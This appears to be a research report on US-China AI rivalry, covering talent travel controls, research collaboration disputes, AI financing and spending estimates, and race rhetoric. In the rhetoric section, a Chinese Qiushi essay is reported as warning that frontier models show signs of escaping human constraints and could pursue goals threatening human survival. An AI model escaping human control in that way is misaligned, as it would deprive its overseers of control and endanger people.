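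How the approvals work legally is also unclear. Song and Guan explain that an employer's permission for a public official to travel is an internal matter, and that border officers can enforce a ban only after the responsible authority has made a formal decision. If the same is true at private AI companies, an engineer who travelled without approval might get through the border but face trouble at work. But an employer who keeps the engineer's passport can prevent the trip without a formal ban.

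Travel controls could drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. They apply once someone has become important, so an ambitious student can avoid them by leaving early. Bloomberg raised this possibility in September, after heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warned in May that the policy might backfire. A Chinese researcher in California might also hesitate to return to Beijing if a senior job there could mean asking permission for family holidays.

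Neither effect has shown up in data so far. The latest retention rate for China comes from the 2025 conference, which predates the approvals. The 2026 papers will also show little about the family rules, because researchers submitted them months before Bloomberg's September report. The clearest early sign would be a rise in the share of new Chinese graduates who start doctorates abroad, although American visa policy also affects that share.

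### Why know-how moves with people

Researchers know more than they write down. Some of this is tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgements that people learn by doing and find hard to put into writing. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone. The ones that succeeded had personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

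AI researchers know things that their papers leave out. A paper usually describes the training method that worked, but the people who ran the training also know which settings failed, which warning signs they could ignore and how to rescue a run that went wrong after several weeks on thousands of chips. Some of this knowledge is secret but could be written down quickly by a departing employee. The rest comes from practice, and a new employer can get it only by hiring the person or working closely with them.

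Researchers usually need months of working together to pass on practical skill, which helps explain why governments restrict people even when the research is public. The 2020 US proclamation keeps some Chinese graduates from learning in American laboratories, and a Chinese exit ban keeps an engineer from teaching a foreign team. A short conference trip passes on little practical skill, so requiring approval for one makes more sense as a guard against someone revealing secrets, meeting a recruiter or not coming back.

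AI know-how may also lose value quickly. Chinese frontier models trail American ones by only months, so a method that gives one company an advantage today may be common in a year or two. Even a temporary travel ban could therefore protect something valuable, but a long one would burden the engineer about as much each year while protecting less and less.

### The dispute over research ties

The security argument for restrictions begins with real cases of theft. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems to benefit Chinese companies. Asia Times describes a case in China, where a rare earth manager was sentenced to eleven and a half years in prison for leaking state secrets to an employee of a foreign metals company. Access controls inside Google were a more relevant defence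 against Ding than a ban on joint university research, which would not have stopped him because he was already working in the United States and copied files.

Supporters of restrictions also worry about legal transfers, such as when a visiting researcher takes home skills with military uses. "The openness of the U.S. system has been exploited," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* (2020). Sacks asked whether the country could stay open and become more resilient. A report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that it could.

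In 2026, the United States moved towards broader limits on research with China. The SIRA Act, introduced in Congress in May, would stop researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals. Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper, lists joint papers, data sharing, staff exchanges and shared supervision of students among the activities the bill would prohibit. In August, the White House was preparing sharp restrictions on federally funded work with China. American scientists warned that these would hurt the country's competitiveness, according to Xinhua's *Scientists say U.S. will suffer if White House bars research with China* (2026), which relayed a Washington Post report.

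Limits on federal grants would mainly affect universities. Companies build the frontier models with their own money, so the limits would protect little of the know-how that matters most for those models. The limits could protect more in areas where universities lead, such as basic research with military uses.

Opponents of restrictions argue that the United States now has more to lose from closing off research than it did when China was far behind. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, reports that joint US-China papers have fallen by some 20% in recent years, with the largest drop in sensitive engineering fields. It argues that blanket limits cut American scientists off from work in a country that now leads in many areas. It is unclear how much of the decline policy caused, because the pandemic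 also interrupted visits and new projects. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) raises a similar concern that political friction may be undoing decades of shared discovery.

Restrictions can also frighten people they don't formally cover. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin academics in the United States in 2021 and 2022, after years of federal investigations, and found that 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. Far fewer seem to have left. In Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of AI researchers, ten in 100 had moved to China. The two groups differ, but the contrast suggests surveys about leaving greatly overstate how many people will go. Fear could still discourage applicants or joint projects.

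Several proposals try to limit only the riskiest work. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, suggest sorting projects by security risk and ruling out collaboration in the highest category. Issues in Science and Technology's *Balancing Research Security and Openness* favours fair case-by-case reviews over treating every Chinese citizen as a possible spy. CSIS's *Research Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition* accepts the security concern but points out that American innovation depends heavily on foreign scientists. Such reviews would preserve more useful work than a blanket ban, but reviewers would have to judge in advance which basic research will later have military uses. Experts still disagree about how open the United States should be, as in Brookings' November 2026 exchange, *Does scientific collaboration with China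 make America stronger or more vulnerable?*

According to press reports, the NeurIPS conference introduced submission rules in March 2026 that excluded authors from institutions under US sanctions. The rules linked to a government search tool that listed many more organisations than the law required the conference to exclude. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. Within days, the organisers narrowed the clause and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. A lasting boycott would have lowered China's measured share of elite researchers, even if no researchers had moved.

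## How much each country spends on AI and through which channels

The United States spends far more on AI than China, but estimates of the ratio range from about 2:1 to 23:1, depending on what analysts count. For AI data centres and the chips in them, the best estimate is about 6:1. American companies pay for these with profits and, increasingly, by selling bonds. Chinese companies use profits, bank loans and share sales, while state-linked investors supply most of the share capital for China's AI chip and server makers.

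### Why estimates of the gap differ

The widest gap is in private investment. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The count covers financing rounds, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes what established companies spend from their own income, such as when Google or Alibaba builds a data centre for itself. A few deals account for much of the total. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times China's total for the year.

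*Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly data centres and chips. Rhodium estimates that China's AI build-out is 15–20% of the American level. It expects Chinese AI capex to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), against about $800 billion in the United States. The rating agency Moody's found a similar gap among the largest companies, with American firms outspending Chinese ones by roughly six to one, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026).

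Rhodium surveyed 13 Chinese cloud, telecoms, AI and data centre companies. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, contributes the most to the forecast increase but isn't one of the 13, so the forecast must draw on more than the survey. The forecast excludes researchers' salaries and probably most investment in chip factories.

The US-China gap is smallest in data centre capacity, which analysts measure by the electrical power a site can supply. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and put China at over 24, a ratio of 2.3:1. Their count, made for the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes data centres for all uses, not only AI, and a half-empty building can count in full. Published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

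| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23:1 | Companies' own spending, most state money |
| AI capex, 2026 forecast (Rhodium Group) | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 5.8:1 | Salaries, most chip factories |
| Data centre capacity, 2026 (Everlyn and colleagues) | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | 2.3:1 | Chip quality, share used for AI |

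Including state money would narrow the first of these gaps. China's guidance funds, set up by the state to steer public and private money to chosen industries, invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to the $12.4 billion of private investment gives $20.1 billion and a ratio of 14:1.

But the money probably didn't flow evenly. The estimate is part of a $912 billion total for all industries, which Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* dates to roughly the past decade. If the AI money also flowed over ten years, it averages $18.4 billion a year and the ratio falls to 9:1. Both results are rough, because 2025 may not have been an average year and the private figures may already include some rounds that state funds joined.

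Goldman Sachs argues that comparing capital spending makes China look weaker than it is. The bank expects five American cloud companies to spend over $750 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones about $100 billion, according to a summary of its note by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Yet China's data centre capacity had reached 60% of the American level by mid-2025. The bank says this is because China builds much more cheaply and the state leads much of the investment. Chinese planners intend to put 2 trillion yuan into a national computing network between 2026 and 2030.

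That plan comes to about 400 billion yuan, or $60 billion, a year. Adding all of it to Rhodium's forecast would give China $199 billion in 2026 and cut the ratio to 4:1. The true ratio is probably between 4:1 and 6:1, because the state telecoms companies in Rhodium's survey are likely to build part of the network.

Goldman's point about construction costs is weaker for AI than for data centres in general, because cheap land and labour lower the cost of the building, while most of the cost of an AI data centre is chips and servers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. That is close to the capex ratio and far from the capacity ratio, so capex is the better guide to AI spending.

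The gap may be narrowing. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. The two estimates may cover different companies, though, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

### American profits, debt and federal money

American AI start-ups raise money from venture capital funds, large technology companies and now the stock market. Anthropic's share listing raised more than $80 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). That is more than six times all private investment in Chinese AI in 2025.

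The big cloud companies long paid for data centres out of profits, but profits no longer cover the cost. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) was $191 billion in 2025, but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. In those six months they borrowed a net $163 billion, mainly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025.

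These companies have also promised to rent data centres that haven't been built yet. Moody's puts the lease commitments of the six largest at about $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for leases that haven't started. Capex figures usually leave out this rent, so they understate how much the companies have committed.

Some suppliers now help their customers pay. *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) describes a deal in which Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power costs for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia's chips. Such deals make it harder to tell how much demand comes from people who use AI, and the supplier loses money if that demand is lower than expected.

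Federal AI grants and contracts came to about $5.9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That is less than 1% of what American companies are spending on data centres in 2026. Most of the federal money was research grants, and the largest funders were the health department and the National Science Foundation. The government may take a larger role, however. In June, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing buying stakes in OpenAI and other AI companies, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026).

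### Chinese profits, banks and share sales

The combined free cash flow of three large Chinese technology companies, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, also fell, from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Part of the fall reflects timing, because Tencent paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI-related purchases. Without those payments, the combined figure would have been about 35 billion yuan.

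Chinese tech companies borrow much more from banks than from bond investors. Huxiu's *荣鼎报告审视中国AI融资* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Rhodium report, says that ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September. Banks require less disclosure than bond investors do, and Chinese banks like data centres as collateral. Borrowing is also cheap. Tencent's long-term yuan loans cost about 2.8% a year in 2025, while the five American cloud companies paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds.

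China's government encourages banks to lend to technology companies. Loans to small and medium-sized technology companies reached 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, up 21.2% in a year, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That figure covers all technology, so it doesn't show how much went to AI. Rhodium Group's *China’s Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) found that state-owned companies across the economy are getting a growing share of bank loans, partly because they can press banks for lower rates. A state telecoms company can therefore probably get cheap credit more easily than a private AI start-up can.

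AI start-ups have few assets to borrow against, so they depend on selling shares. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, including money from stock market investors. These four alone have raised more than twice what all Chinese AI companies got from private investors in 2025, so the 23:1 ratio is a poor guide to 2026. Large companies sell shares too. In August, Alibaba announced a HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) share sale to pay for AI.

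Local subsidies are the hardest part to count because the Chinese government doesn't publish details of the grants and tax breaks that cities and provinces hand out. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025) cites research showing that more than 98% of companies listed on mainland exchanges received subsidies in 2020. It also argues that cheap state loans and share purchases are far more common in China than elsewhere. Nobody has a reliable national total for AI. The security company Recorded Future judged in 2025 that China's public funding for AI likely exceeded that of American federal and state governments combined, which is plausible given how small the federal total is.

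### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund buys shares instead of giving grants, so the state can get its money back if a company succeeds. *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* draws on Wang's interviews with investors and start-up employees in China to describe how money moves through several layers. The national venture capital guidance fund launched in 2025 is an example.

1. The central government chooses priority industries and creates a national fund. In this case, the economic planning agency and the finance ministry set it up with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion).
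2. The national fund puts money into regional funds. There are three, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities near Hong Kong, and each has about 30 to 47 billion yuan.
3. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, which private venture capital firms usually run. Local governments and private investors are meant to add about a trillion yuan over the fund's life.
4. The smaller funds buy shares in start-ups and attach conditions. Local officials often require a company to invest some of the money in their area.
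5. The investors get their money back when the company lists on a stock exchange, finds a buyer or buys back its own shares.

More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a buyback clause, which makes the company repay the investor with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for listing. If a fund invested 10 million yuan at 8% simple interest and the company failed to list within five years, the company would owe 14 million yuan, perhaps when it could least afford to pay. The founder is also personally liable in about two thirds of deals with such a clause.

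These conditions shorten the time that start-ups have to succeed. The national funds plan for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change jobs every three to five years and want results before they move on. Wang finds that start-ups often have only three to five years to produce a return. This short deadline favors companies that sell robots over those doing basic research on new kinds of models.

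Headline totals for China's guidance funds exaggerate how much the state spends. The 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) that Wang reports for the end of 2024 is money that investors had committed, not money they had paid in. Excluding infrastructure partnerships, the funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, 62% of their target. Adding national and regional funds together can also count the same money twice when it passes from one to the other.

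However, the layers can hide state ownership. WireScreen (2026), a company that traces corporate ownership, found eighteen government bodies behind 18.1% of Moonshot AI's Beijing company. Counting only direct shareholders could miss some of them.

Guidance funds favour chips over models. Since 2023, guidance funds and other state investment platforms have provided 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, mostly state-owned, have provided another 14%. Private investors provide most of the money for AI models and applications. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* also finds that semiconductors get the most state support. This may be starting to change, since The Wire China reported in June that China's national AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek.

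China's government funding of AI has had mixed results. When the government signals that it favours an industry, many local funds back similar projects. Many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, and planners have scrapped more than 100 projects. Yet Stanford SCCEI found that companies backed by government funds at first produced less software than those backed by private investors, but grew faster afterwards. This doesn't prove that the money caused the growth, because companies with less output have more room to grow and local governments may have become their customers. CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* calls this funding model "no silver bullet" but finds many advantages over older kinds of industrial policy.

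### Whether money or chips limit China more

Most debate about what holds Chinese AI back concerns American chip controls. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing limits "will be probably more decisive" in the long run. He argues that Chinese AI earns too little to pay for itself and that its other sources of money are unreliable. Profits from shopping and advertising depend on households, which are spending less freely, share sales depend on investors' mood, and the state prefers to fund chips.

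Rhodium estimates that Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8% of the $139 billion that Chinese companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Revenue also falls far short of spending in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $105 billion a year, or about 13% of American spending. Both percentages compare one year's revenue with the price of equipment that lasts several years, and they leave out indirect income. Tencent, for example, says AI helped raise its advertising revenue by 22% in the second quarter.

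Profit margins are better evidence for Wright's view. Alibaba's cloud business had a profit margin of about 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 39% for Amazon's and 34% for Google's, although the companies define profit slightly differently. Gross margins fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% at Z.ai, and from 25% to 18% at MiniMax. Chinese customers are used to free or very cheap software, and competitors keep cutting prices. Chinese start-ups also have less funding to fall back on, a tenth of the American level according to Yap (2026) in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*.

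So far, however, a shortage of chips has limited the big companies' spending more than a shortage of money. Tencent's capex fell during 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Rhodium expects spending to grow faster in 2026, partly because Chinese factories are making more chips and Nvidia's H200 has become easier to buy. Alibaba still held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and similar investments in June, according to Huxiu's *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026), and investors quickly ordered more shares than it had planned to sell.

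Chinese developers are also coping with the shortage, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though engineers lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. Wang disagrees with Wright for a different reason, arguing that Chinese AI companies have more trouble finding customers than investors.

Chip supply and funding probably both limit spending, but for different companies. ByteDance and Alibaba can raise money and would buy more of the best chips if they could, while DeepSeek's founder has said "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Tighter chip controls would hurt the large companies most, while a long fall in share prices would be worse for the start-ups.

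### Defence spending on AI

Neither country publishes a full figure for military AI spending. The US Defense Department spent about $600 million on AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, 74% of the $810 million spent by all federal agencies. This certainly understates US military AI spending, because it excludes secret programmes and probably much of the AI inside larger weapons projects. The department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but most of that was for drones, which cost far more than the AI in them.

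China publishes a total defence budget without a separate figure for AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021, from public purchasing records, that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. That estimate and the American figure of $600 million come from different years and methods, and both leave out secret purchases, so the public data can't show which military spends more on AI or how fast the gap is changing.

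### Limits on cross-border investment

Foreign investors once paid for much of China's technology industry. They took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023. Funds that raise money in dollars brought in nearly 14% of new Chinese venture capital in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

American rules account for part of this retreat. In August 2023, President Joe Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies. The rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban some deals and require investors to report others. Congress wrote outbound investment limits into law in December 2025. The US government wants to stop the contacts, management advice and prestige that American investors bring, as well as their money.

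But most of the fall to 20% came before Biden's 2023 order. Chinese policy had already frightened many investors. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, and they investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi over its New York share listing and forced it to delist. The United States had also threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges in a dispute over audits. Some investors, though, withdrew before the order took effect because they knew it was coming.

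Both countries also screen foreign investment. An American government committee can block Chinese purchases of technology companies on national security grounds. Since January 2021, China has required a security review before a foreign investor takes control of a company in a sensitive field, including important information technology.

Chinese state funds filled much of the gap that foreign investors left. In 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money that Chinese venture funds raised. Limits meant to deprive Chinese technology companies of capital may therefore have made them more dependent on the Chinese state.

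### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

Share prices of AI companies fell steeply in both countries in late 2026. By 20 November, China's STAR 50 index of technology companies had lost 43% since late July. In the United States, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November and closed about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the American fall partly to worries about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off.

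The Chinese fall is a greater danger to AI start-ups because they rely heavily on selling shares. Investors had also priced some of them optimistically. Before the worst of the fall, DeepSeek's valuation was about 163 times its yearly revenue and Moonshot's about 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. American cloud companies are more exposed to the bond market, where investors had already become more cautious. In February, investors offered nearly $5 for every dollar of bonds the companies sold, but by July they offered less than $2.

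Cytera argues that China could cope better with a long downturn because American investors may stop funding AI as soon as returns disappoint, while Chinese state funds and banks can keep weak projects going for political reasons. This argument is convincing for chip factories, data centres and power grids, but less so for the companies that build frontier models, since most of their money is private and Rhodium expects any increase in state support to go mainly to chips. Keeping weak projects going also leaves less money for better ones.

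### Spending because of rivalry or for profit

Most American AI spending would probably go ahead without competition from China, since companies and their investors supply nearly all of it. Rivalry may still increase spending indirectly, for example if officials approve data centres faster because they fear falling behind, but nobody has measured how much this adds.

Rivalry more clearly influences Chinese state spending. MERICS finds that China made "independent and controllable" AI a key objective as it faced American export controls. China's largest chip fund, the Big Fund, received another 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024. Spread over five years, that would be about $9.5 billion a year, equal to about 7% of the $139 billion that Rhodium forecasts for Chinese AI capex in 2026. Most of that capex comes from companies such as ByteDance, which have commercial reasons to invest.

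Wang presents American pressure as a cause of faster Chinese spending. China set up its 60 billion yuan national AI fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Those rules are unlikely to have prompted the fund, because one of that size takes more than a few days to prepare. The controls of October 2022 are a more plausible cause, but they can't explain the whole policy, because the Big Fund dates from 2014.

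American export controls have also created new profits. A Chinese chipmaker that struggled to compete with Nvidia can sell much more when its customers can't buy Nvidia's best chips. Private investors who back such a company want a return, but that return depends on the rivalry between the US and China, so spending can't be divided neatly between profit and rivalry as motives.

Private investment can move in the opposite direction to US-China tension. China attracted 48% of the world's AI equity investment in 2017, before the trade war and the chip controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). By 2024, venture capital fundraising in China across all industries had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, Wang reports. Private funding shrank as relations worsened, partly because foreign investors left. Chinese capex then jumped in 2026, partly because Washington eased restrictions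 and let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

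## What American and Chinese leaders say about the AI race, and what the language does

American leaders usually describe AI as a race that the United States must win. Chinese leaders more often describe it as a shared benefit and accuse unnamed countries of restricting it. Part of this difference comes from the texts having different audiences. There is little systematic evidence that hostile language is increasing in either country, but fear of the other country does affect domestic arguments. In autumn 2026, when Americans argued over whether to slow AI down, both sides cited the danger of a Chinese lead.

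### Race language and enemy language

Polarising rhetoric casts the other side as an enemy and the contest as one that only one side can win. Speakers often do only one of these. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", said in July 2025 that "the United States must win the AI race", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). This is race language, which presents AI as a contest between countries with one winner, but the same words could describe a contest between friendly competitors. China's state security minister described enemies but not a race when he warned of AI in the hands of "hostile forces".

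Acknowledging competition is milder than demanding dominance. A commentary in China Daily called AI competition between the two countries "real and unavoidable" and recommended joint work on safety standards to soften its effects. A useful way to judge such language is by whether it leaves room for both countries to end up better off, as the commentary does and a demand for dominance does not.

### The official plans of 2025

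The two governments published AI plans three days apart in July 2025. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must secure "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a position only one country can hold. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarises the aim as American supremacy in the race with China. But much of the plan is ordinary domestic policy, such as cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and training workers.

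China presented its plan for foreign readers at a conference in Shanghai. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and stresses global solidarity. A month later, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, telling ministries and provinces to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The policy's targets are more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

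| Text | Main audience | How it presents AI | How it treats the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Winning the Race*, July 2025 | American agencies, companies and allies | A race to win | Names China as a rival |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Foreign governments | A public good | Doesn't name the United States |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Chinese ministries, provinces and companies | A tool for the whole economy | Doesn't name the United States |

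Comparing the two July plans exaggerates the contrast, because Washington was mainly addressing Americans and Beijing was addressing the rest of the world. AI Plus is a fairer match for the American plan. It is also less combative, since China can meet its targets for how widely it uses AI without beating anyone.

Chinese leaders also set competitive goals at home. The American plan is more openly about dominance, but the State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre, a position only one country can hold. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance and a nationwide effort to master advanced chips and basic software.

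Translation also changes the tone. In an unofficial English translation of the Chinese text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says AI "can also be" an international public product. "Public product" is just a literal translation of the usual Chinese term for a public good. The verb matters more, because "can be" leaves open whether AI will benefit everyone, while the official English version states that it will.

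China used similar language a year later. In July 2026, its economic planning agency and other departments issued another plan covering areas such as data, computing power and open-source development. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) presents the plan as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. This language is weak evidence of calmer relations, because governments write such documents to win support from other countries.

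Commentators can condemn rivalry and take part in it in the same article. A writer for China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, criticised "zero-sum thinking" about AI but also attacked "Western technological hegemony" and saw a chance for China to break the West's monopolies. A researcher who counted only the article's appeals for cooperation would misclassify it.

### The Qiushi essay of November 2026

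On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an article on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

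The author presents loss of control as a danger to all countries and blames none of them for it. The essay is less conciliatory about trade and diplomacy, where the author accuses "individual countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs that bypass the United Nations. The author says this has damaged trust between the major powers and delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The United States isn't named but is clearly the main target.

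On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version of the essay that repeats the warning about human survival but leaves out the complaints about export controls and clubs. The omission may not be political, because the short version reproduces only the essay's opening section. But it is friendlier than the journal version, so readers who judge Chinese policy from it may get a different impression.

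The key phrase is also hard to translate. In English writing on AI, an "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, until they far exceed human ability. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can mean this too, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could just mean a period of fast progress. The warning about human survival is equally clear in both readings.

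The essay's author recommends red lines, risk monitoring and emergency plans, but doesn't call for slower development. The author also suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some readers see the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. It may have given more prominence to an existing concern, since two months earlier The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as already preparing for some of these risks.

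The essay understates China's current position by citing a World Bank figure that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, which leaves at most 13% for China and all other developing countries. China alone has about a third of the notable models in Stanford HAI's list for 2025. The World Bank figure probably covers a longer period or uses a broader definition of a model. It suits the essay's portrayal of China as a supporter of poorer countries.

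### How researchers measure rhetoric

Counting words is the simplest way to look for a trend, but the result depends on what the count is compared with. In 2020, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI over seven years. The number that framed AI as a competition rose, but their share of the total fell. For example, if race articles go from 20 out of 100 to 60 out of 600, their number triples but their share halves. The number indicates how often readers meet the idea of a race, but the share is better evidence of whether writers increasingly see AI that way.

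Counts of mentions can also measure attention to AI rather than hostility. Stanford HAI reported in 2025 that mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries had risen 21.3% in a year. A speech about AI in schools counts as much as one about a Chinese threat, so the increase reveals very little about rivalry.

Changes in vocabulary can create false trends. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered a replacement for the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "The Era of Super Intelligence". If officials follow the order, a search for "AI race" will find fewer results even if they otherwise talk about China as before. Searches in Chinese have a similar problem because the common word for competition, 竞争, covers everything from school exams to trade, while 竞赛 is closer to a race and forms part of the term for an arms race.

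Coding documents by hand takes context into account. Researchers write rules for what counts as race language, and two people apply the rules separately to the same passages. Simple agreement between them can be misleading when the wording is rare, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

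Suppose two coders each mark 10% of passages as race language and agree on 90% of all passages. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is only moderate agreement despite the high raw percentage.

Survey experiments test how wording affects people by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and comparing their answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in 2018 with 2,000 American adults. Some read a nationalist argument about AI, and others read about the risk of war or humanity's common interests. On average, participants supported both investing more in military AI and working hard to cooperate with China. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so people who favoured competition were about as likely as others to favour cooperation.

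None of this research shows that polarising rhetoric rose in 2025 and 2026. No published study appears to follow the same offices in both countries through those years with one set of definitions. The titles of White House documents offer a rough comparison. Trump's 2019 order was about "maintaining American leadership" in AI, Biden's 2023 order was about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and Trump's 2025 plan was about "winning the race". The change since 2023 is striking, but three titles from two presidents are too few to show a trend. China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition in 2017 and concentrated on adoption in 2025, which doesn't suggest that its language has become more hostile.

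### How race language could make caution look like defeat

Securitisation theory explains how an ordinary policy question can become a matter of national survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A leader declares that something threatens the survival of the country or another valued group, then asks for measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy or suspending the usual rules. Securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The theory explains how a threat gains political force, so it applies equally to real and imaginary threats.

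The same reasoning can change how people see AI safety. Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by three months. Officials would normally weigh the delay against the harm the test might prevent. If they believe the country is in a race for survival, they see the delay as three months given to an enemy, and anyone who supports the test has to explain why losing is acceptable.

Chinese officials use a related idea against the United States. The *Qiushi* essay's term for treating too much of AI as a security matter, 泛安全化, contains the usual Chinese translation of "securitisation". Yet the essay also declares AI itself a threat to humanity's survival, so this kind of securitisation could support cooperation between the two countries.

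In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is risky even if no race exists, because it can persuade governments to start one and discourage careful discussion of how to develop AI. An actual race could lead developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. Winning might also be dangerous if it gave one group too much power. They suggested that researchers describe AI as a shared project instead.

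In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the claim that China was racing the United States to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He found little evidence for it in China's actions and warned that Americans could make it come true by acting on it. The main goal of AI Plus, released a few months later, is AI adoption, which supports his finding as far as the Chinese government is concerned.

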